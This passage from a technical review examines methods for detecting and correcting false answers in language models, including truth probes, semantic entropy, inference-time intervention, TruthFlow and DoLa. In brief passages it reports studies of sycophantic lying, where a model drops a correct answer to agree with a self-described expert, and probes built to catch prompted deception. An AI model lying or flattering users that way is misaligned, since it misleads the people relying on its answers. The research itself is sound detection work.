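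Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe in *Inside-Out* on graded answers. Those labels are unlikely to have supplied the individual facts that the probe found, because a single direction has no room to store the answers to questions outside its training set. But the labels do help the probe pick out one useful signal among many, and the model may never use that signal when it writes. "Hidden knowledge" here means information that a trained classifier can extract, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model holds a belief and fails to express it.

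Another measure of confidence comes from sampling. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" fall into one group, so differences in wording don't count. With 62% of answers for Sydney and 38% for Canberra, the entropy is 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, and the operator has reason to distrust the answer. If the model said "Sydney" every time, the entropy would be zero. Semantic entropy therefore misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

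It is also slow, because ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer. Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trained probes to predict from the activations of a single pass whether the semantic entropy would be high. The training labels come from sampling, so nobody has to grade any answers. The probes still miss consistent errors, because they are trained to predict low entropy when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney".

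### Truth, common belief or the form of the sentence

If a probe gives a high score to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it may have detected truth or some other property of the sentence. "Canberra" and "Australia" often occur together, the sentence contains no "not", most reference books agree with it, and a person asking about the capital would expect that answer. Critics of probes have devised tests with statements that have some of these properties but not others.

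The first of these tests used negated statements, because a probe that measured only how closely a city and a country are associated would accept "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal* that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann showed it failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues argue that models represent truth along two directions, one that reverses when a statement contains "not" and one that does not, and that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes them.

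Poulis and colleagues showed that the result depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had a near-perfect AUROC on statements of that kind but an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it ranked almost every false negation above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same training data produced a probe that worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Much of the failure in the early layers may come from reading the activations before the model has finished processing the statement. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements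 together with their opposites also helps.

They also tested whether their probes merely detect likely text. They built a dataset of non-factual text that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes did well on statements where truth and likelihood go together, but worse than chance on some datasets where they diverge. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Likelihood therefore can't explain everything a truth probe detects.

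It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate the two. The Australian example could, because many people think Sydney is the capital, so a probe for common belief might score Sydney as high as Canberra. A proper test would need many such misconceptions, with true and false versions that match in length, tone and use of negation. TruthfulQA includes many misconceptions, but its true and false answers differ in style.

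The limited evidence on rewording suggests that it can make truth probes unreliable. In a handful of examples from Azaria and Mitchell, the classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99. Misspelling his surname lowered the score to 0.71, and replacing "basketball player" with the rare word "basketeer" lowered it to 0.05. Poulis and colleagues cite a larger study, in which Haller and colleagues (2025) corrupted the input statements, as further evidence that truth probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed. Huang recommends paraphrases and matched statements with reversed labels as standard controls before using a probe's direction for steering.

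### Unseen topics and larger models

Applying a probe to a new kind of task is a stricter test than applying it to a new topic. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same but made the statements harder, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The model needs the same facts but also has to count. A usable direction appeared only in later layers, as it did for arithmetic, and probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well. A probe that works for capitals may therefore fail on a question that combines several facts. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction and helped probes transfer between simple recall tasks, so the prompt used to train a probe should match the one used at inference time.

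The truth signal can also vary within a single answer. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for it in the reasoning text before the answer and found it mixed up with the type of step, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact. The paper suggests that each type of step needs its own direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one direction could distinguish true from false statements in every domain. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. Nearly all the probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model gave an answer, then changed it to agree with a user who claimed expertise, as it might by switching from "Canberra" to "Sydney" for a self-described geographer. In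 the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction.

Yet a probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on a narrow dataset usually learns a mixture of the two. This explains how earlier studies could reach opposite conclusions from similar experiments. The finding is less useful to an operator, because the combined probe was tested on new examples from domains it had been trained on. Its success shows that those domains share a truth direction, but not that the direction works in other domains. Chat training also seems to matter. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model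 and 0.62 in the chat version.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one way training data can cause a truth probe to fail. If a researcher fits the probe only on cases where the model follows its instructions, the data may not distinguish the true answer from the one the instructions prescribe. The probe can then fail in other contexts, even though a different linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

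*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang et al., 2026) is more sceptical, concluding that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. If so, a probe should easily catch an invented town given as Australia's capital, because the model has little to recall about it. "Sydney" would be harder to catch, because the model recalls a great deal about Sydney and its link to Australia. Users are also least likely to notice plausible mistakes like this.

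Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, suspected that probes at a single layer pick up too much of the wording. Their method subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's, at every token, and feeds the changes in order to a small recurrent network. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer. Oddly, this classifier scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, while one trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead over the linear probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

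It is also doubtful that the gain comes from the subtraction. The same network with ordinary activations transferred better from ARC-Challenge, at 83.6%, though worse from another science dataset. When Damirchi and colleagues limited the network to the middle layer, the average fell to 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from combining many layers. All these tests used answer options supplied by the dataset, and the method has yet to show the same advantage on text that a model writes freely.

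Probes on larger models still have trouble transferring, as the results on Llama-3.3-70B show, but they can be very accurate for a narrow purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe on the same model. In a role-playing test, the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. This kind of probe is meant to detect when a model has been prompted to lie. The test doesn't show that it would also detect a mistake, such as a model writing "Sydney" because "Sydney" has the highest logit.

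### Probes and token probabilities

A model's token probabilities are an alternative to its internal states as a signal of truth, but they are a poor one when comparing sentences that differ in length or wording. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common. The comparison is much fairer when only the answer changes, such as "Canberra" or "Sydney" in the same sentence.

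Studies disagree on whether probes are more accurate than methods based on the model's output. Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 71%, compared with 56% for the best method based on OPT's output, and Gekhman and colleagues also found a clear advantage for probes. But *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found no advantage in a model with four billion parameters. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities detected wrong TriviaQA answers better than probes did in all five of its models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. However, it used only 500 questions to train and test the probes.

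Part of the disagreement comes from how good the model's own output was as a baseline. OPT hardly did better than guessing when Azaria and Mitchell asked it to judge statements, so that baseline was easy for a probe to beat. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities when they could see lettered answer options. Probes have the clearest advantage when something distorts the output, such as the misleading prompts that Burns and colleagues used. For ordinary factual questions to a capable model, anyone who proposes a probe should first show that it beats the token probabilities when both are rescaled in the same way.

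The signals also differ in what they cost and in when they become available.

| Signal | Preparation | Extra work for each answer | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None, or rescaling on held-out answers | Almost none | With each token |
| P(True) | A few worked examples | A further pass over the question and answer | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy | A method for grouping answers by meaning | Several more answers | After all the samples |
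| Linear probe | Labels, a search over layers, access to activations | One weighted sum for each token scored | Before the first answer token |
| Trajectory classifier | Labels, access to activations at every layer | About 16% more time in the simplest setup of Damirchi and colleagues | After the answer |

A linear probe on a model with eight billion parameters adds about 4,000 multiplications to the billions that each token already requires. The harder part is getting labels to train the probe and access to the model's internals.

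Probes can produce a score before the model has written anything, which is often given as their main advantage. A system could use that score to decline or to look the answer up. Roy and colleagues found such an early signal, but it was weak, with an AUROC of 0.66 in one model and 0.63 in another. The timing advantage over token probabilities is also smaller than it seems. The confidence of a complete answer can't be calculated until the answer is written, but the probabilities for its first token are available before the software picks that token. In a sentence about Australia's capital, for example, the operator can already see 62% for "Sydney" and 38% for "Canberra" when the model reaches "is".

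In long answers, a warning is most useful when the model introduces a doubtful name or date, before later sentences build on it. Obeso and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), trained probes to flag invented entities, such as people, places and citations, as the model writes. A single score for the whole answer would come after those later sentences were written, and it would not show the user which name to check.

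## Shifting activations toward true answers

A probe can flag "Sydney" as a doubtful answer, but that does not make the model write "Canberra". In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to change what a model writes by pushing its activations along directions associated with truth. They had found that on TruthfulQA, probes on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, were about 40 percentage points more accurate at judging answers than the model was at writing them. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because guessing gets about half of true-or-false judgments right but very few open questions. Still, the gap suggested that the model had information it was not using.

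### How ITI works

Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair yields 1,024 activations, each a vector of 128 numbers. They trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

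They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top $K$, usually 48. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\theta$. They also measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$, so that heads with a wide range get a larger push. While the model generates text, the software adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each selected head's output at every token, where $\alpha$ is a strength chosen by the operator. The attention step of layer $l$ becomes

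$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_{l,h}\,\bigl(a_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}\bigr)$$

where $x_l$ is the residual stream, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ produces without the intervention, and $Q_{l,h}$ maps the shifted output back into the residual stream. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta$ is zero.

Suppose a head produced only two numbers, which average (0.26, 0.28) on true answers and (0.20, 0.20) on false ones. The difference, (0.06, 0.08), has length 0.10, so $\theta$ is (0.6, 0.8). With $\sigma = 0.08$ and $\alpha = 15$, the software adds $1.2\,\theta$, or (0.72, 0.96), to the activation. A typical activation for a false answer goes from (0.20, 0.20) to (0.92, 1.16).

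That shift is 12 times the distance between the two averages. The proportions are realistic, since a probe on this head would be right about 79% of the time if both groups were bell-shaped. ITI therefore pushes the head far past both its usual "false" values and its usual "true" ones, to values it would hardly ever produce by itself. The model probably still works because the 48 heads are fewer than 5% of the total, and their output is added to that of all the others.

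The added vector is the same for every token and every question, so adding it takes almost no extra computation. An operator can store it in the model as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds, and Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 model edited this way. Once the vector is stored, the operator can no longer switch it off for a single request.

Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing $K$ and $\alpha$, so they tried a range of values. As the strength $\alpha$ increased, the score for answers that were both true and informative rose and then fell. Stronger shifts also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. They left the choice of strength to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or about getting an answer.

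### What ITI achieved in 2023

The best-known result concerns Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI raised its joint score, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues call this score truthfulness in their summary. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, so almost all answers remained informative. Informative answers fell more for Vicuna, another fine-tuned relative of LLaMA. Its true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6% and its joint score from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

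LLaMA-7B's joint score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% at a strength of 20. The same setting raised its cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 2.41. Vicuna's cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so the typical probability it gave to the actual next token roughly halved.

ITI needed few examples. Li and colleagues used about 40 questions, with some 300 labelled answers in total, to find useful heads and directions, and another 40 or so to choose the settings. With this amount of data, ITI brought LLaMA-7B to a joint score of 43.5%, compared with 36.1% for fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting, which only adds example questions and answers to the prompt, scored higher at 49.5%, and combining it with ITI gave 51.4%. A user without access to the model's internals could therefore get most of the benefit from few-shot prompting alone, though it makes the prompt longer.

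To test whether the directions worked beyond TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues applied them unchanged to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects). All three tests were multiple-choice. For the first two, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one that GPT-4 had written.

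In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that ITI often made free-text answers less accurate. With directions again taken from TruthfulQA, ITI lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of true answers from 57.8% to 49.2% on Natural Questions, from 64.0% to 58.6% on TriviaQA, and from 36.7% to 25.8% on HaluEval, where the joint score fell by half. Even on TruthfulQA, ITI lowered the joint score of four of the six models they tested. They were comparing ITI with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well. Still, their results are a reason not to treat the multiple-choice gains as evidence that ITI helps a model write correct answers to new questions.

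### What later methods changed

Much of the later work questions whether each head has only one truth direction. Li and colleagues had already found that a second probe, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, still performed better than chance. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained several perpendicular probes and used them together. It also took activations from a wider range of positions in the text, because the signal at the end of a finished answer may differ from the one present while the model is still writing. It reported that the truthfulness of Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA rose from 40.8% to 74.5%.

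*TruthX* (2024) is designed to make answers more truthful without changing their subject. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them, to map each activation into two smaller spaces, one for meaning and one for truthfulness, and edits only the truthfulness space. It reports an average gain of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models. Wang, Cao and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured a joint score of 49.5%, compared with 44.6% for the unchanged model and 43.1% for ITI.

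*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) edits activations by projection instead of addition. It compares a model's activations on neutral prompts with those on true answers, and separately with those on false answers. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, to identify which components of the activations vary together with each group. The edit keeps the components most closely linked to true answers and removes those most closely linked to false ones.

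The spectral method learned its projections from HaluEval and was tested on TruthfulQA, which is a stricter test than ITI's use of one dataset split for training and testing. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of questions where the best true answer had the highest probability rose from 37.0% to 39.4%, while ITI left it at 37.0%. The share of free-text answers that were true rose from 47.4% to 50.7%, but the joint score rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the multiple-choice gain shrank to 0.1 points.

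In the two-number example, ITI makes the activation more than five times as long, and later parts of the model may process such a long vector badly. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) instead approximates a rotation, which changes a vector's direction but keeps its length. It reflects activations from the "false" side of a learned boundary to the other side, then adjusts their angle. The paper reports a clear improvement over added steering vectors on TruthfulQA.

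Using the same steering strength for every answer is a further weakness, because a strength that corrects one answer may spoil another. LITO, a 2024 method described by Wang, Cao and colleagues, generates answers at several strengths and trains a small recurrent network to choose among them. This multiplies the computation needed for generation. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) also varies the intervention, to cover different categories of hallucination.

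TruthFlow goes furthest and computes a new vector for every question. Wang, Cao and colleagues plotted the step from false to true for many questions in one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, reduced to two dimensions. Many of the arrows pointed well away from the average. For each training question $q$ they therefore computed a separate correction

$$d_q = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation over the tokens of an answer. A new question comes without reference answers, so the method has to predict $d_q$ from the question alone. It does this with flow matching, in which a network learns how to move step by step along a straight line from one vector to another, here from the activation at the end of the question to $d_q$. The software then projects the predicted correction onto the 10 to 20 main directions among the training corrections and adds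 the result to every token at one middle layer.

TruthFlow raised the joint score on TruthfulQA by 1 to 15 points for all six models. On the three other question sets, the share of true answers stayed within one point of the unchanged model's. Those smaller changes are better evidence that the method does little damage than that it helps, although Wang, Cao and colleagues call them a significant improvement.

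TruthFlow's ablation also makes it doubtful that the individual corrections cause most of the improvement. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the joint score was 48.0% without steering, 48.2% with individual corrections but no projection, and 61.2% with both. Almost all of the gain appeared only after adding the projection, which uses the same few directions for every question. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the individual corrections accounted for about 6 of the 15 points gained. Resolving this would require comparing TruthFlow with a single fixed vector restricted to the same set of directions.

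Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, examined the side effects of truthfulness steering on faithfulness. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthX raised the joint score on TruthfulQA from 57.6% to 63.6%, but a score for understanding how the events in a passage relate fell from 17.4 to 5.8. Their method, SPACE, ranks heads separately for each task, keeps those near the top of both rankings, and steers them toward a region that the two tasks share. It improved both scores on all six models they tried. However, the second test measures comprehension of a passage, which is only part of writing an answer that agrees with the passage.

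Wang, Li and colleagues also give a proof that the regions for factual and faithful states must overlap. The proof assumes that any blend of a factual state and a faithful state is both factual and faithful. Because a blend can be 100% factual state, this assumption already places every factual state in the overlap. The support for SPACE therefore comes from its experiments, where intervening on heads that were good at at least one of the tasks worked worse than intervening only on heads that were good at both.

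These gains cannot be ranked across papers. Three of the papers report a joint score on TruthfulQA for the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but their baseline scores differ.

| Method under test | Unchanged model | ITI, in the same paper | Method under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral editing | 33.3% | Not reported | 33.7% |
| TruthFlow | 44.6% | 43.1% | 54.9% |
| SPACE | 57.6% | 59.9% | 67.1% |

The unchanged model's score varies by 24 points across the papers, more than any of the methods improved it. The papers use different judges, and differences in prompts and test questions may also contribute. SPACE's table mixes published results with new runs. ITI lowered the score by 1.5 points in one of the two papers that measured it and raised it by 2.3 in the other, far from the doubling on Alpaca.

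### From predicting truth to producing it

ITI relies on the assumption that if a direction predicts whether an answer is true, moving activations along it should produce true answers. But a direction can predict truth because it tracks something that tends to accompany true answers, or because it carries information that later layers ignore. In either case, moving activations along it would not correct the model's answers.

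In Li and colleagues' experiments, the methods that best predicted truthfulness were not the best for steering. Steering LLaMA-7B along the probe's direction raised its joint score only to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of averages. A probe trained on all heads together reached 84.4% accuracy, slightly better than the best single head, but using its largest coefficients to choose where to intervene gave a joint score of 39.2% and sharply raised cross-entropy, to 4.01. Similarly, a variant called NL-ITI replaced the linear probes with small neural networks to make them more accurate, but in the tests by Wang, Cao and colleagues, it left four of six models with a lower joint score than without steering.

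There is a structural reason to expect trouble. If the later layers simply passed an added vector $v$ along, its effect on the logits would be roughly

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx W_U\, v$$

which doesn't depend on the question. A vector that raised "Canberra" over "Sydney" for Australia's capital would do the same when a user asked for Australia's largest city, where "Sydney" is right. It would have no particular tendency to raise "Ottawa" over "Toronto". To promote the correct name each time, the later layers must combine the push with what they have computed about the question. They can do this, since they are not simple linear maps, but nothing in ITI ensures that they will. A fixed vector can much more easily raise words that suit many questions, such as "no" or "not".

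Some evidence favors a causal effect. Random directions raised LLaMA-7B's joint score only to 31.2% at their best strength, although this control isn't perfectly matched because they also changed the model's predictions on web text far less. Swapping the roles of true and false examples in the spectral method lowered its multiple-choice score to 35.1%, below the unchanged model's 37.0%. In a free-text example on the code page for ICTNLP's *TruthX*, Llama-2-7B-Chat listed five famous cases when asked which UFO report later turned out to involve aliens. With a positive edit it answered that there was no accepted evidence of aliens, and with a negative edit it fluently invented details such as an alien who spoke in clicks and whistles. These directions clearly influence what the model writes, but it is less clear that they help it recall the right fact.

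In *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026), Roy and colleagues tested recall by asking seven models 500 TriviaQA questions. They counted an answer as right if it matched the reference after minor clean-up. For each model, they reduced the activations to their main components and took the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. They added this direction to the residual stream at the last position before the answer, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried shifts of one, two and three standard deviations along and against this direction, and counted how many wrong answers became right.

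| Model | Parameters | Right without steering | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
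| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Confidence here is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, adjusted for length. It outperformed the probe most in the two biggest models, by 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the paper's text gives 0.157 and 0.087 for the same comparisons.

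None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers. Steering at the final layer didn't help either, roughly as the logit argument predicts, because almost no computation remains after that layer to adapt the push to the question. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that their steering method may have been too crude. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

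A third explanation, at least as likely for most of these models, is that they did not know the answers. GPT-2 Small got 13% of the questions right and presumably lacked the facts to answer most of the rest. No steering vector could have supplied those facts, so its result is weak evidence about whether the direction is causal. Roy and colleagues did not sort the errors by whether the model knew the answer. The two largest models are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B made about 180 errors and steering corrected none of them, so a true repair rate above 1.7% is unlikely for any one steering strength.

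An exact zero is still strange, because Roy and colleagues also report 0% when the models sampled their tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of token somewhat random. Sampling turns some wrong answers into right ones even without steering. For example, if "Sydney" were half a logit ahead of "Canberra", a model would still write "Canberra" in about a third of its samples at that temperature. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed or how many right answers steering made wrong. A replication should report both numbers, because without them readers can't tell whether the direction has no effect on truth, the edit barely affected the output, or there was a fault in the code or the counting.

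Roy and colleagues edited one layer at one position by at most three standard deviations, while ITI edits 48 heads at every token by 15 or more. Defenders of steering can therefore argue that this was a much smaller intervention than ITI. Using one layer is a more serious limitation than using one position, because later layers can cancel a single edit more easily than a series of them. The single position matters less because TriviaQA answers are mostly short names, and the model predicts the first token of the name from that position. The strengths are hard to compare, since three standard deviations of the whole residual stream may be a larger disturbance than 15 in one head.

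The *HACK* experiments by Simhi and colleagues support the reply. Steering 48 heads corrected some TriviaQA errors even on facts the models seemed not to know, though at a lower rate of 5–7%. At that rate, Roy and colleagues would have seen 9 to 13 corrections among Qwen's 180 errors, but they saw none. Their result therefore can't be a general rule about steering and recall. It does show that a direction can work as a detector without being useful for correction, so researchers have to test correction separately for each model and type of edit.

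Differences in the kind of error being tested probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model resists popular falsehoods, and a general push toward doubt can help with that without helping the model recall more facts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct claimed that Einstein had flunked French and geography, but with TruthFlow steering it answered that he had not flunked any subject. When asked what happens if you rub an old lamp, it described a genie without steering, but wrote that nothing usually happens with TruthFlow. Both corrections are denials, as are many of TruthfulQA's true answers. TriviaQA questions require a particular name, which doubt alone doesn't supply. This would explain why ITI could double Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA but lower Llama-3's on TriviaQA.

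The question about Australia's capital involves both. Many people believe the capital is Sydney, so a push toward doubt may well make the model less likely to write "Sydney", but the model still has to recall the name "Canberra" to write it. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" would count as true on TruthfulQA but wouldn't tell the user what the capital is.

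## Choosing tokens by comparing layers and attention heads

An operator can also change only the token scores, not the activations, by favoring tokens whose scores increase most relative to a less informed prediction. That prediction can come from an early layer of the same model or from a copy of the model with some attention heads switched off.

### Predictions from intermediate layers

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so software can multiply any layer's vector, and not just the last one, by the unembedding matrix and read a prediction from it:

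$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this readout in 2020 as the "logit lens". It can work without extra training because the residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer. But training fits the matrix only to the last layer, so readouts from earlier layers can mislead. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that early layers of Gemma 2 9B gave one token a probability of nearly 1.

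Chuang and colleagues used the readout to follow LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. When the model was about to write "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", its prediction was still changing in the last few of its 32 layers. For words like "was" and "the", and for words it copied from the question, the prediction had settled by the middle layers. They inferred that facts tend to enter the prediction in the later layers. They illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, where "Seattle" keeps about the same probability throughout, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in those layers.

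### How DoLa picks a token

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", rewards tokens for this late gain. At each position, the software reads out a set of early layers and picks the one whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. It measures the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_N(x)\log\frac{q_N(x)}{r(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_j(x)\log\frac{q_j(x)}{r(x)}$$

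Here $q_N$ is the last layer's prediction, $q_j$ an earlier one, and $r$ the average of the two. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If $M$ is the layer with the largest divergence, each candidate token $x$ gets the score

$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)$$

Suppose the last layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40, while the chosen early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.10. "Sydney" scores log(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 and "Canberra" scores log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39. The method picks "Canberra" because its probability quadrupled between the two layers, while that of "Sydney" barely rose.

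Choosing tokens by the ratio alone would often produce nonsense. If an unrelated token had a probability of 0.01 in the last layer and 0.0001 in the early one, it would score log(100) = 4.61 and beat both cities. DoLa therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer. The cut-off here is 0.045, which excludes the unrelated token. The same rule prevents DoLa from replacing easy words that the last layer already predicts with high probability. If the last layer gives "the" a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so DoLa has to choose "the".

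A wrong answer can still pass this test. If the probability of "Melbourne" rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the token would clear the cut-off, score 3.91 and beat "Canberra", even though the last layer gives "Canberra" eight times the probability. Huang points out that a token's growth across layers can reflect a recalled fact, an instruction, or an increasingly confident mistake.

DoLa also needs some tuning. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four groups and used validation data to choose which group to search. Later layers worked best for TruthfulQA, and earlier ones worked best for long passages and reasoning. Using a single fixed layer was less dependable because the best choice could change between samples of the same mathematics problems, from layer 10 in one to layer 2 in another. Choosing layers at random gave worse results than not using DoLa.

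### What DoLa improved

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. The table shows percentages for free-text answers to TruthfulQA, without and then with DoLa. The last column counts answers of "I have no comment".

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
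| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The paper describes the gain in truthfulness as consistent, but truthfulness fell for the 33B model, as mentioned earlier. With DoLa, that model gave about 17 more answers per 100 questions that were both true and informative, and about 6 more that were false. That is a good trade if a false answer does less than about three times as much harm as a useful answer does good. Still, DoLa mainly changed how willing the model was to answer. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the unchanged model had no comment, but with DoLa it wrote that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

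The 65B model's gain also came largely from a greater willingness to answer, since fewer uninformative answers accounted for about 10 of its 14 extra points. The two smaller models are better evidence that DoLa improves factuality, because they rarely declined to answer even without it, and their share of true answers rose by 10 to 12 points.

Gains outside TruthfulQA were smaller. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the models gained 1 to 3 points and the smallest model lost slightly. DoLa increased generation time by only 1–8%, which made even modest gains attractive. However, each extra readout is about four times as large in Llama 3 as in LLaMA for a vector of the same length, because Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and LLaMA's has 32,000.

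### DoLa on other model families

Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a fault in the original multiple-choice scores. Researchers normally score an answer option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are negative, so longer options tend to score lower. The original evaluation instead added up DoLa's raw scores $F$ without first applying softmax to turn them into probabilities. They found that these raw scores were positive, so every extra token raised an option's total. TruthfulQA's correct options are often the longest, so this scoring favored them for their length.

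They demonstrated the bias without using DoLa. They shifted the logits of the unchanged LLaMA-7B until all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. The benchmark's measure of the share of probability assigned to true answers rose from 41% to 62%. DoLa reached 62% without softmax and 52% with it. Most of the apparent improvement on this measure could therefore come from a change that carries no information about truth.

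With the scoring corrected, they searched over groups of layers and plausibility cut-offs and reported the best result for each model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the correct option, without and then with DoLa. In FACTOR, the model has to identify the correct continuation of a news article.

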